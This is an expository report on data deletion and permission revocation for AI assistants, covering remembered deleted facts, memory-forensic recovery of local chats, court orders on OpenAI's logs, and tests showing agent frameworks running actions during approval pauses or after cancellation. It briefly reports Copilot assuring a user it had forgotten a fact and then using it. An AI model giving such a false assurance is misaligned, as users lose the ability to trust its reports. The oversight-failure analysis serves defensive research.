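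The Copilot user went further, deleting the fact from "Saved memories" and asking the assistant to forget it. Copilot replied that it would not retain the information but later referred to it. Ohrimenko attributes this to the copy in the chat history. Copilot's assurance was misleading because a language model can generate such a reply whether or not anything has been deleted.

Gemini lets users delete individual messages, but in the Paris example described earlier, it still named the city after the deletion. The remaining messages included the reply about swimming in the Seine and one that recommended the Louvre and two other Paris museums. Gemini could have inferred the city from either one.

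Gemini can estimate a user's location from her internet address, but Ohrimenko ruled out this explanation by running the test outside France. The user had also told Gemini at the start to rely only on information shared in the chat. Gemini therefore much more likely drew on the remaining replies than on a hidden copy of the deleted messages.

In all three tests, deleting the entire conversation would probably have removed the copy responsible. But the user would also have lost everything else in the conversation, which is the problem Ohrimenko designed DeLLM to solve.

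Ohrimenko reported the results to the companies, which acknowledged her reports and her planned publication date. She does not mention any promised changes in the paper. ChatGPT's behaviour, at least, is consistent with OpenAI's instructions, in which the company warns that deleting a saved memory does not remove mentions of it from past conversations.

Each demonstration is a single example, so it shows that a product can repeat a deleted fact but not how often it does. Running BEMULA's dialogues and their control versions on the commercial products would help measure the frequency.

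### Conversations recovered from a phone's memory

Some apps run a small language model on the user's own phone instead of a provider's servers. The provider then has no copy to delete, and researchers can examine the device directly. Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues did this with a program called ORISA in *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*. According to Oygenblik's *ORISA Accepted to IEEE SP 2026*, the researchers are at Georgia Tech and the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted their paper.

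They began with IRIS, an Android app advertised as "Privacy-Focused". IRIS wrote no chat logs to the phone's storage, and pressing "new chat" deleted the old conversation with no way to reopen it. But the conversation was still in working memory, the temporary storage a running program uses.

IRIS held it there both as the list of tokens in the conversation, which software can convert directly back into text, and as the key–value cache. This cache contains numbers that the model computes from the tokens so that it does not have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new word. Over five exchanges, it grew from 7.71 to 19.48 megabytes. When the user deleted the chat, the app discarded its record of where the cache was but left the numbers in place.

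Xu and colleagues then tested ten popular Android apps with three models, Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. They ran each combination with context windows (the amount of text the model can use at once) of 256 and 512 tokens, for 60 configurations in total. In each session, they entered invented project notes, such as codenames and PINs, until the conversation exceeded 1,024 tokens. They then deleted the conversation in the app and copied the app's working memory while the app was still running.

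ORISA recovered every token that had been inside the context window in all 60 configurations. It also recovered an average of 38.02% of the older tokens, which the model itself could no longer use, and 32.60% of the corresponding cache. These two averages come from the paper's results table; its abstract gives different ones. Averaging the individual results by window size gives about 20% of the older tokens for the 256-token window and 56% for the 512-token window.

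ORISA can also load the recovered data into a new copy of the model with a larger context window and continue the conversation. When Xu and colleagues asked these restored sessions to list the project notes, the sessions listed an average of 46. The paper reports this as a recovery rate of 169.6% because the original sessions had only 27 notes inside their context windows. But the researchers had entered an average of 94 notes, so the restored sessions listed about half of them.

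To check whether a restored session behaves like the original, Xu and colleagues asked 30 pairs of sessions the same 15 questions. Ten were about notes the model had received, and five were about things nobody had told it. The scores matched exactly, both overall and in every app the paper lists separately.

| | Original sessions | Restored sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about notes | 291 of 300 | 291 of 300 |
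| Invented answers about things never mentioned | 26 of 150 | 26 of 150 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that investigators can treat the restored session's answers as credible evidence, but the results support only the narrower claim that the restored model answers much as the original would have. Both the original and the restored model invented answers to 17% of the questions about things they had never been told. When asked for a client's passphrase that nobody had mentioned, one model replied "DEBUG-ON-2025". The recovered tokens are better evidence because they are the actual text of the conversation.

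All ten apps run their models with the same open-source software, llama.cpp, so a weakness in that software could explain all 60 results. However, Xu and colleagues also adapted ORISA to an app built on different software, mllm, and in one session recovered 34% of the tokens from beyond the context window, so the problem is not unique to llama.cpp.

The attack also requires special access. Xu and colleagues used a phone they had modified to give them full control, though they note that police often use commercial tools or undisclosed security flaws to obtain the same data. They also assumed the app was still running when investigators seized the phone. Their experiments do not show how long the data would last after the user closed the app, restarted the phone or began another conversation, which could overwrite it.

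Developers could prevent most of this recovery by overwriting the tokens and cache whenever a user deletes a chat. Until they do, running a model locally keeps a conversation from the provider but does not protect it from someone who takes the phone soon after the user deletes it.

### Reports that deleted memories returned

Users have also complained that ChatGPT's memories return after deletion. In an undated post on OpenAI's forum, *CRITICAL PRIVACY BUG*, one user reports deleting a detailed personal profile from the settings and telling ChatGPT to erase everything. According to the post, ChatGPT still used the information in every new chat and repeated the whole list on request. The user attributes the problem to a faulty cache on OpenAI's servers.

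The post is weak evidence for that diagnosis because the user could not see the servers and does not mention deleting old chats, files or custom instructions. At least four explanations fit what the user describes.

- **Another source.** The information may have remained in an old chat or a file. The request to erase it could also have created a new copy if it repeated the details.
- **Delay.** The deletion may not yet have taken effect everywhere. Google warns of a similar delay in Gemini, where deleting an email or photo from a connected app may not affect the assistant's answers until days later.
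- **A guess.** The model may have inferred some details from other information or simply guessed them. This is unlikely for a long and specific profile.
- **Failed deletion.** OpenAI's software may have kept using a memory that it should have removed.

A controlled test could separate these explanations. A researcher would open four groups of new accounts with no connected apps, files or custom instructions. In three groups, she would give each account a random code that the model could not plausibly guess, such as the label on an imaginary spare key. She would then delete the saved memory and every chat containing the code in the first group, and only the memory in the second. She would delete nothing in the third, to confirm that ChatGPT can normally retrieve the code. The fourth group would never receive a code.

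She would then start a new chat in each account and ask for the label without mentioning the code. She would ask in some accounts immediately, in others after a week and in others after more than 30 days. She should ask only once in each account, because an answer containing the code would put the code back into the chat history.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The code returns only in accounts that still have the chat | Another source |
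| The code returns after complete deletion, but not after 30 days | Delay |
| The code returns more than 30 days after complete deletion | Failed deletion or an undisclosed copy |
| Accounts that never received the code produce it | A guess, or an error in the experiment |

The researcher could add an ordinary fact, such as owning a dog, to measure guessing. If the assistant stated this fact as often on accounts that never received it as on accounts that had deleted it, guessing would explain the answers.

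Detecting a rare deletion fault would require many test accounts. If deletion failed in 1% of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 accounts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Finding none would therefore be good evidence that the failure rate was below 1% under those conditions. A test of only ten accounts would miss a 1% fault about 90% of the time, so finding no failures would be very weak evidence.

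### What users expect deletion to do

Some users expect deletion to be less final than it is. Futurism reports that Bucher, a professor, lost years of work stored in ChatGPT. He complained that OpenAI sold subscriptions without basic protection against such a loss and had given him no warning. OpenAI replied that it asks users to confirm before they permanently delete a chat, and that deleted chats "cannot be recovered".

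OpenAI's statement concerns only what the user can get back, not how long the company's own copy remains.

Some users may expect more privacy than they get. Torek (2025), in *For Survivors Using Chatbots, ‘Delete’ Doesn’t Always Mean Deleted*, writes about people who have experienced domestic violence or stalking. They may ask a chatbot about restraining orders, shelters or custody because it seems private. Wrongly believing that a conversation was deleted could be dangerous for them if an abuser or a court later obtained it.

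These accounts illustrate two possible misunderstandings but don't show how common either is. To measure that, researchers could show a sample of users each control and ask what would remain in the chat history, saved memories and provider's servers after using it. They could then compare the answers with the provider's terms. "Don't mention this again" would be a useful control to include because it only hides information.

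### Which promises outsiders can test

An ordinary user can check promises about a product's visible behaviour, such as whether a deleted chat leaves her history, whether a saved memory survives the chat's deletion and whether a temporary chat creates new memories. She can also test whether the assistant still uses a deleted fact, by using a random code as the fact and a second account for comparison. But the fact may still be in storage even if the assistant never repeats it.

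Apps that run on a phone allow a stricter check, because a researcher can search the device for the deleted text itself, as Xu and colleagues did. Searching a commercial provider's servers the same way would require the provider's cooperation or a legal order. Without either, users have only the provider's word that it meets the 30-day deadlines, removes old logs and backups, and separates reviewed chats from their accounts.

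Users can partly test a provider's promise not to train on their chats. A user could put a unique phrase in a chat with training turned off, then try to get later models to complete it. Success would be strong evidence that the provider had broken its promise, but failure would prove little, since models seldom repeat text from a single chat.

Even a careful test of an assistant's answers can miss a change in what the provider keeps. Torek describes how a US court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve chats that users had deleted. A user who tested only ChatGPT's replies could not have detected the change.

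## Court orders and regulators' cases on deletion

The order that Torek describes arose from a copyright lawsuit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Other news publishers later brought similar suits. The publishers allege that OpenAI trained its models on their articles without permission and that ChatGPT reproduces those articles for users. Users' chats could be evidence of that reproduction, but OpenAI was deleting some of them, as its terms promised.

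### The order to keep deleted chats

In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep all its output logs, the records of what users typed and what ChatGPT replied. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, refused. But she asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete, and by May OpenAI had not said it would. Wang's *Order* (2025), issued on 13 May, directed the company to "preserve and segregate" all output logs it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

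Wang was concerned that deletions could bias the evidence. The logs contained tens of billions of conversations, so both sides expected to study a sample. At the January hearing, she had imagined a user who used ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, heard about the lawsuit and deleted the chats. If such users deleted more than others did, a sample of the surviving chats would understate the copying. In a second *Order* three days after the first, Wang (2025) refused to reconsider because OpenAI had not answered this point.

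OpenAI (2025) replied in a formal objection that the publishers had no evidence of anyone deleting chats to hide what they had done. It also calculated that the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data was irrelevant to their claims, which leaves at most 60 relevant chats per million. It argued that this did not justify the cost of rebuilding its storage or the harm to users who had confided in ChatGPT because they could delete what they wrote. OpenAI's argument was strongest for its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. API customers on standard terms cannot choose which logs to delete, since all of them expire after 30 days, so selective deletion could not have biased those records. Wang still kept the API logs under the order.

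District Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the case, rejected the objection on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright. This inference is weaker than evidence that users had done so. Wang had meanwhile approved OpenAI's proposal to compare samples of deleted and retained chats, which could test the assumption directly. The publishers described the outcome in a later filing, but it is redacted in the public version.

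According to OpenAI's public statement, *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most API customers. It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, and API customers whose contracts stop OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI had no data from those API customers to preserve, which protected them more securely than a promise to delete would have.

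OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted data ended on 26 September 2025, under the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). Under the agreement, OpenAI must still preserve the data it already held, with no end date, except for data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It must also keep new logs from accounts linked to dozens of website domains that the publishers listed, wherever the users are.

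If Ruth had deleted her chat in June 2025, it would have disappeared from her history as usual, but OpenAI would have had to move its copy to separate storage. If she had written from New York, the copy could still be there. Lightcap says the remaining data dates from April to September 2025. It probably starts in April because chats deleted in the second half of that month were still awaiting erasure when Wang issued her order. He says only a small, audited legal and security team can open the data, and only to meet legal obligations.

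OpenAI's terms allow it to keep deleted chats for legal reasons, so the order did not contradict them. OpenAI's position under European law was less clear. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU or member-state law, so an American court order does not qualify by itself. OpenAI might have relied on the separate exception for legal claims. On whether the order violated the GDPR, Lightcap said only that OpenAI was complying because it had to follow the law.

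### The chat logs given to the publishers

The publishers also wanted to read users' chats. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, they first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and later accepted 20 million for an initial review. Fox News' *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy* gives the period of this sample as December 2022 to November 2024, so it is separate from the deleted chats that OpenAI set aside in 2025. Most of the people affected had left their chats in their history.

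In October 2025 OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang instead ordered it to produce all 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that she concluded a complete analysis needed the apparently irrelevant chats too. One reason is that measuring how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles also requires the chats in which it didn't.

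OpenAI called the demand an invasion of privacy. The publishers called that concern a pretext for withholding evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2025). On 5 January 2026 Stein upheld Wang's decision. He found that she had given enough weight to privacy, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). Removing names from the chats reduces the risk to users, but the remaining details may still identify the writer, as they may in the chats that Google's reviewers read.

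In its first attempt to remove such details, OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result unusable, and a version with fewer redactions followed in January. Protecting people in free text is hard because almost any phrase might identify someone.

*New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company introduced a filter against reproducing copyrighted books and articles. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these conversations as anonymous and recently discovered. Such collections matter for deletion because a de-identified copy is no longer linked to an account. If Ruth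 deleted a chat that OpenAI had already copied into such a collection, OpenAI's published exception for de-identified chats would allow it to keep the copy.

### The dispute over whether OpenAI kept the data

On 9 July 2026, News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the evidence. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of consumer chats and almost all its API logs after the Times sued, and that it kept deleting after Wang told it to stop. OpenAI had to replace more than a million of the 20 million chosen conversations because they had disappeared, which the publishers blame on deletions made while the order was in force.

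The timing matters because the duty to keep newly deleted data ended in September 2025 and OpenAI did not deliver the sample until December. A deletion in October would not have breached the order, though the agreement left in place OpenAI's general duty to preserve evidence. Wang has treated the question as open, referring at a February 2026 hearing to a continuing issue about whether OpenAI had complied.

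A deletion that harms the publishers' case may be what a user requested. If the publishers' account is right, it is some of the best available evidence that OpenAI removed chats from its main logs, which nobody could establish by questioning ChatGPT. It is weaker evidence about backups and other copies. The motion also describes tables that keep logs searchable for 30 days before OpenAI deletes them or compresses them for longer storage. At a hearing in May 2026, OpenAI's lawyer confirmed a 30-day period even for data marked for deletion, "so that we can go back".

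The publishers also allege that OpenAI misled the court about what it could find. OpenAI's representative, Vincent Monaco, declared in May 2025 that the company's systems could not search a large set of logs for specific content. The publishers say his testimony in April 2026 revealed earlier searches of this kind, including searches of a collection of 78 million de-identified conversations. Much of that testimony is blacked out in the public version, so outsiders cannot fully compare the two statements.

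The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats and to tell the jury about the deletions. OpenAI responded in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). It also argued that the motion misrepresents routine practice in large lawsuits, as Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports. The publishers' allegations therefore remain contested, even where they cite sworn testimony.

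### The transcripts that Alexa kept

In May 2023 the US Department of Justice sued Amazon on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, accusing the company of keeping data from its voice assistant, Alexa, that it should have deleted.

Alexa saved a recording and a written transcript of what a child said. According to the FTC, when parents asked Amazon to delete this information, Amazon failed to remove the transcripts from all its databases. It allegedly also deleted location data from only some of the places where it was stored. The agency also objected that Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent intervened. Children speak differently from adults, so the recordings were valuable for improving Alexa's speech recognition.

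A transcript is a derived record, like the summary an assistant might write about Ruth's treatment. If only the audio is deleted, the transcript still contains the words, which are usually what a parent cares about and are easier to search than a recording.

Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million civil penalty. The settlement required it to delete inactive child profiles, explain its retention and deletion controls to users, and set up a privacy programme for location data. Most relevant to AI developers, it also banned Amazon from using voice or location data covered by a deletion request to create or improve its products. This made ceasing to learn from a record a separate duty from deleting it, a distinction that a provider might otherwise miss.

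Parents could see whether a recording had disappeared from the Alexa app, but they could not search the databases behind it. The FTC can compel a company to provide internal documents and testimony, so its investigators can compare what the company tells customers with what its engineers built. A private lawsuit gives the parties similar powers under a judge's supervision, but these powers do not always produce a quick or reliable answer. The publishers in the OpenAI case were still disputing what the company could search more than two years after the Times sued.

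Records from such cases can document a company's internal practice in more detail than any outside test could. They cannot show how common a failure is, because regulators investigate companies they already suspect and litigants sue those they have claims against. A settlement also leaves the facts partly unresolved. Amazon, for example, denied breaking the law, and no court tried the allegations.

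### Orders to delete models

A company that trains a model on data it should not have used still benefits from that data after deleting it. The FTC addressed this problem in its 2021 case against Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The agency alleged that Everalbum had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and had used some of those photos to develop face-recognition technology. It also said that the company had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts but had kept them indefinitely.

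The settlement required Everalbum to delete three kinds of material:

- the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts;
- numerical descriptions of faces, if the users had not expressly consented to their creation;
- any face-recognition models or algorithms developed with users' photos or videos.

Everalbum had to destroy the whole model, so nobody needed to determine how much each photo had contributed or remove particular people's influence from the weights. The FTC later used the same remedy against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022 over a children's weight-loss app, and against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023 over face recognition in its shops.

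To show compliance, Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted the material. The agency could also demand further reports and records. These requirements give a company a strong reason to tell the truth, but a sworn statement is not a technical check. An engineer might have left a copy of the model on a forgotten server without the signer knowing. Nor could any inspection fully rule out a hidden copy, for the reason Garg and colleagues gave when they limited their definition to honest providers.

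Destroying a model is also easier to justify when the model has one purpose and wrongly obtained data was central to it. A general language model may be trained on trillions of words, with only a tiny share from people who had objected. Deleting the whole model would affect millions of users who had no part in the wrongdoing, so such an order would raise a question of proportionality that the Everalbum case did not.

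### Europe's review of the right to erasure

In 2025, 32 European data protection authorities examined how more than 700 organisations apply the right to erasure, rather than looking only at those suspected of breaking the law. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, coordinated the review. It covered small firms, large companies and public bodies. Some authorities opened or continued formal investigations, while most gathered facts through questionnaires.

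The Board reported that many organisations struggled to set retention periods for backups and to make sure that erased data was removed from them. Restoring a backup after a failure can also bring back deleted data, unless staff keep a list of erased items and delete them again.

Some organisations anonymised data instead of deleting it, but used techniques that were too weak. Under the GDPR, data is anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used. Replacing Ruth's name with a number would not meet this standard if the rest of the record still identified her. The "de-identified" chats that OpenAI exempts from deletion may also fail it for this reason.

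The review gives a better idea than a lawsuit can of how widespread these difficulties are, but it does not measure failure rates. Answers to a questionnaire depend on what an organisation knows and is willing to admit. The participants also came from many sectors, so the results do not describe AI assistants in particular.

### Models trained on unlawfully processed data

The Board had already considered AI models in *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The first issue was whether a trained model still contains personal data. The Board decided that authorities must examine each model to find out, although developers had argued that weights are only numbers. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract training data about a person from it or obtain such data through ordinary questions, even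 by accident.

The Board then set out three situations in which a developer had trained a model unlawfully.

| Situation | Effect on later use |
|---|---|
| The model contains personal data and the same developer uses it | The authority decides case by case whether the unlawful training also makes the later use unlawful |
| The model contains personal data and another company uses it | That company should have checked appropriately whether the developer trained the model lawfully |
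| The developer made the model anonymous before anyone used it | The GDPR does not apply to the model's operation if that involves no personal data, so the earlier breach does not affect it |

The third situation gives developers a reason to make models that do not reveal their training data. A developer could be fined for obtaining Ruth's chat unlawfully and still be free to use the resulting model, provided it could show that the model was anonymous. The studies of memorisation described earlier suggest that this could be hard to prove, since a model may reveal facts about a person without repeating any of her words.

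Where a breach does affect the model, the remedies the Board listed include fines and temporary limits on use. An authority can also order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If that is impossible, it can order the developer to erase the entire dataset or the model itself, but only if doing so is proportionate. This remedy is close to the FTC's, but the explicit proportionality test would make it harder to apply to a large general model.

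The Higher Regional Court of Cologne drew on the Opinion in May 2025, when a German consumer organisation sought an urgent injunction to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court refused, accepting for the purposes of the urgent proceedings that Meta could rely on its legitimate interests instead of users' consent. Because it found the planned training lawful, it did not have to decide what should happen to a model trained unlawfully.

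## Withdrawing permission: protocol analysis and tests of revocation

Where a company relies on consent, a user has a legal right to withdraw it, but that right does not determine what happens to credentials already issued and jobs already set up. For example, suppose that on Monday Ruth asks the assistant to watch her mail for letters from the hospital, pass any new appointment to a separate scheduling agent, and send her colleague an update on Friday. On Wednesday she disconnects her mail.

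### From the consent screen to a queued job

When Ruth approves access on the consent screen, the assistant usually receives two credentials. The access token opens her mailbox but often expires within an hour. The refresh token lasts longer, and the assistant uses it to obtain new access tokens without asking Ruth again. A long task may last longer than its first access token, as South (2025) notes in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body. A task that runs from Monday to Friday therefore needs something like a refresh token.

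RFC 7009, published in 2013, defines the standard procedure for revocation. The assistant sends a token to the authorisation server that issued it and asks the server to invalidate it. The standard requires servers to support this for refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. Once the refresh token is invalid, the assistant can't renew its access. A server that can also invalidate access tokens should then invalidate those issued under the same grant, though the change may take time to reach all its machines.

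How soon a revoked access token stops working depends on how the mail service checks it. A service that checks every request with the issuer will reject the token promptly, while one that checks only the token's signature and expiry date will accept it until it expires. If the assistant deletes its own copy without contacting the issuer, the token remains valid for anyone else who holds it.

The assistant can let the scheduling agent read the hospital's letters by exchanging its token for a second one under another standard, RFC 8693. The new token can carry fewer permissions and identify the agent acting for Ruth. However, the standard does not tie the two tokens together, and it leaves each deployment to decide whether revoking the first also revokes the second. A server could record which token came from which and cancel them all, much as a lineage graph does for memories, but only for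 tokens it issued itself. A scheduling agent at another company might therefore keep its access. According to *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), OAuth handles a single handover well, but no deployed standard verifies longer chains.

A message scheduled for Friday is the hardest to stop after permission is withdrawn. If the assistant has already placed it in a queue, the queue service may check the token only when it accepts the job.

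| Stage | What revocation stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | New requests, once the service learns of the revocation | Requests until expiry, if the service checks only the signature and date |
| Refresh token | Renewal of access | Access tokens already issued, if the server can't cancel them |
| Second token, for another agent | Whatever the deployment cancels together with the first token | The other agent's requests under its own token |
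| Queued job | A job that must present a valid token when it runs | A job whose only check was on entering the queue |

All this assumes that each agent has its own credentials. A survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues found that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys. Cancelling such a key stops every agent that uses it, so organisations are less likely to cancel it promptly.

### Four things a user may want from withdrawal

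When Ruth disconnects her mail, she may want the assistant to stop reading new messages, stop using what it has already copied, abandon what it has started and reverse what it has done. Token revocation is designed to stop it reading new messages. Revocation also prevents new changes to her mailbox, but it stops pending jobs only if they still need the token, and it does not affect copies or completed actions.

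Copies can be anywhere the assistant put them. In their survey of the field, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that a cached result can remain after access to its source is lost. Disconnecting an app from ChatGPT leaves chats and memories in place, so Ruth would have to remove the hospital's letters from those separately.

To reverse a completed action, the assistant has to take a new one, and it may need the access that Ruth has just withdrawn. She might do better to have it cancel Friday's message before she disconnects her mail.

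### A job that survives three successful stops

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give an example in which a few successful stop commands do not end a task. A remote worker, a program that takes jobs from a queue, serves two projects, A and B, each with its own authorisation. Project A's agent places a job in the queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. To stop project A, the operator then cancels the task and receives confirmation, revokes the token that started it, and sees the agent's process exit.

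All three steps have succeeded, but the queue accepted the job before any of them, so the worker still runs it and turns the reservation into a completed transaction.

Each step established less than the operator needed to know. The confirmation meant a service had accepted a request to cancel, and in MCP and A2A, two common agent protocols, cancelling only attempts to stop the work. The exit ended only one process on one machine. Revocation invalidated one token, which the queued job no longer needed.

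Shutting down the worker would have stopped project A's job, but it would also have stopped project B, whose permission is still valid. Leaving the worker running risks letting project A's job continue under project B's permission. Zhou and Zhang's VERA system addresses part of this problem by keeping a shared agent authorised as long as at least one independent chain of permission supports it. Zhu and Wang also ask what to do about work already released under the chain that the operator has revoked.

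### Barriers where actions take effect

The method has two stages. First, the system withdraws the authorisation at its source, so no one can issue or delegate new permissions under it. Then every service where an action could take effect installs a barrier that rejects work relying on the old authorisation. The second stage is necessary because a job that already has permission doesn't have to return to the source for more.

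Let *c* be the withdrawal, *b*ₚ the barrier at service *p*, and *k* any action that *p* accepts under the old authorisation after the withdrawal. With ≺ meaning "happened before", the method requires

*c* ≺ *k* ≺ *b*ₚ

for every such action. A late job can therefore still succeed between the withdrawal and the barrier. The service must issue a receipt for each one, as it must for any action that it had accepted earlier but not yet finished. The operator then knows what got through, though nothing has undone it.

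A shared worker may finish one of project A's jobs only if project B's permission is enough on its own, and the system must record the change of authorisation before the job continues. If the job needs permission from both projects, it stops when either one withdraws it.

Jobs that move between services need separate accounting. If one service checks its queue just after sending a job and the other checks just before receiving it, both can correctly report an empty queue while the job is still in transit. Zhu and Wang give every handover a unique identifier and require the system to match it with exactly one acceptance, rejection or expiry.

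The system then returns one of three verdicts:

- **Quiescent:** every service has installed its barrier, and the system has accounted for all work under the old authorisation.
- **Not quiescent:** the system has found a job, credential or message that could still cause an action, or an action that got past a barrier.
- **Indeterminate:** evidence is missing or contradictory.

Waiting never turns either of the last two verdicts into the first. If a service can neither list its pending work nor block it, the verdict stays indeterminate, because an observer can't tell whether a job is still waiting. A mail provider that offered only a "disconnect" button would get this verdict for any job it had already accepted. The method is therefore as useful for showing which services can't support a reliable stop as for certifying that a stop has occurred.

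### The 17 test cases

Zhu and Wang implemented the method and ran it on 17 cases they created. The most useful comparison varies only how the controller tries to stop a job that the worker has already scheduled.

| Attempt to stop the job | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | The action took effect in both |
| Withdrawal at the source, no barrier | 1 | The action took effect |
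| Withdrawal and barrier | 2 | The barrier rejected the action in both |
| Withdrawal and barrier, then a restart | 1 | The barrier rejected the action |
| Withdrawal and barrier, with a process still holding old information | 1 | The barrier rejected the action |

The other ten cases covered missing evidence, jobs in transit, shared work, and attempts to reuse or alter a certificate. All 17 cases gave the expected result. A separately written checker produced the same result for each case and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered to conceal an error.

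These results show that the software follows its design. They do not measure how often revocation fails in practice, since Zhu and Wang chose the cases, defined the correct outcomes and wrote both the software and the checker. The worker was a real process, but it only wrote harmless entries to a local file, and the tests contacted no outside service. The tests also did not measure token revocation or process exit, so the counterexample's claims about them rest on argument. The argument is convincing because it requires only a queue that doesn't recheck permission before running a job.

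### Stop controls in six agent frameworks

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether six open-source frameworks that developers already use to build agents could still let an action occur after the work was paused, rejected, cancelled or timed out. The basic tests used small fixed programs without a language model, so their results depend on the frameworks and not on a model's choices.

| Framework | Another action ran during an approval pause | An action ran twice after approval | An action took effect after cancellation | An action took effect after a reported timeout |
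|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | It has no approval step before an action | No result | Yes | No, but the timeout error appeared only after the action had finished |

The first fault arises because agents often do several things at once. An approval request pauses only its own branch of the work, while other branches continue. If a developer puts the question "May I tell your colleague?" on one branch and the step that sends the message on another, the message can go out before Ruth has a chance to say no.

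Khan located this fault by running 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled for the same step as the approval request ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps ran during the pause, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval on the same branch. A LangGraph developer can therefore avoid the fault by making each consequential action depend directly on its own approval.

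The cancellation fault has a different cause. In the Python frameworks, it appeared when a tool ran on a worker thread, a separate line of execution inside the program. Cancelling made the main program stop waiting for the tool, but the tool kept running. Three of those frameworks did stop tools written in a style that Python can interrupt, so whether "cancel" works can depend on a programming choice that the user never sees.

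Khan then connected four language models to LangGraph and gave each three tasks likely to trigger the first fault. Across 1,200 runs, the consequential action took effect during the pause 215 times. The count ranged from 0 of 300 runs with a DeepSeek model to 133 of 300 with GPT-4o. A run counted when the model requested a consequential action and a harmless lookup together, and Khan's program then placed the approval request on a different branch from the consequential action. That arrangement made the fault almost certain, so the differences between models mostly reflect how often each one made several requests at once.

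Results on less contrived tasks were mixed. In 431 turns from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark by other researchers, no batch with an action needing approval also included a harmless lookup. However, GPT-4o combined two consequential actions in 9 of its 52 batches that included an action needing approval. On five tasks that each called for two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may plan differently, but users should not have to rely on a model requesting one action at a time.

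Khan also collected 13 incidents from the frameworks' public issue trackers. Six involved repeated work, two involved cancellation and five involved parallel approvals, but in none of those five did anyone report an action that took effect while someone was deciding. There is thus evidence of the repetition and cancellation faults outside the laboratory, but the approval fault has so far appeared only in experiments. Users may also miss the approval fault, because to notice it they would have to compare the time of the action with the time of their decision.

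### Keeping track of what remains authorised

A barrier has to check which permissions are still valid, and after a revocation it cannot work that out just from a list of who could do what beforehand. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two cases. In the first, an organisation lets one agent export data, and that agent passes the permission to a second agent. In the other, the organisation has also given the second agent permission directly. Both agents can export data in both cases, but if the organisation withdraws the first agent's permission, the second agent loses its own only in the first case.

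The number of such hidden differences grows quickly. Suppose *N* agents form a chain in which each receives permission from the one before it. Any agent could also have received a direct grant from someone further up the chain, and there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible grants of this kind. None of them changes who can act today. Each becomes decisive if someone revokes every other grant to the same agent. At least

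2^(*N*(*N* − 1)/2)

different situations therefore look identical until a revocation occurs. For ten agents the exponent is 45, which gives about 35 trillion situations. Recording which of the 45 grants exist takes only 45 bits, however, so storage is cheap. The risk is that a summary leaves out a grant that seemed redundant when someone wrote it.

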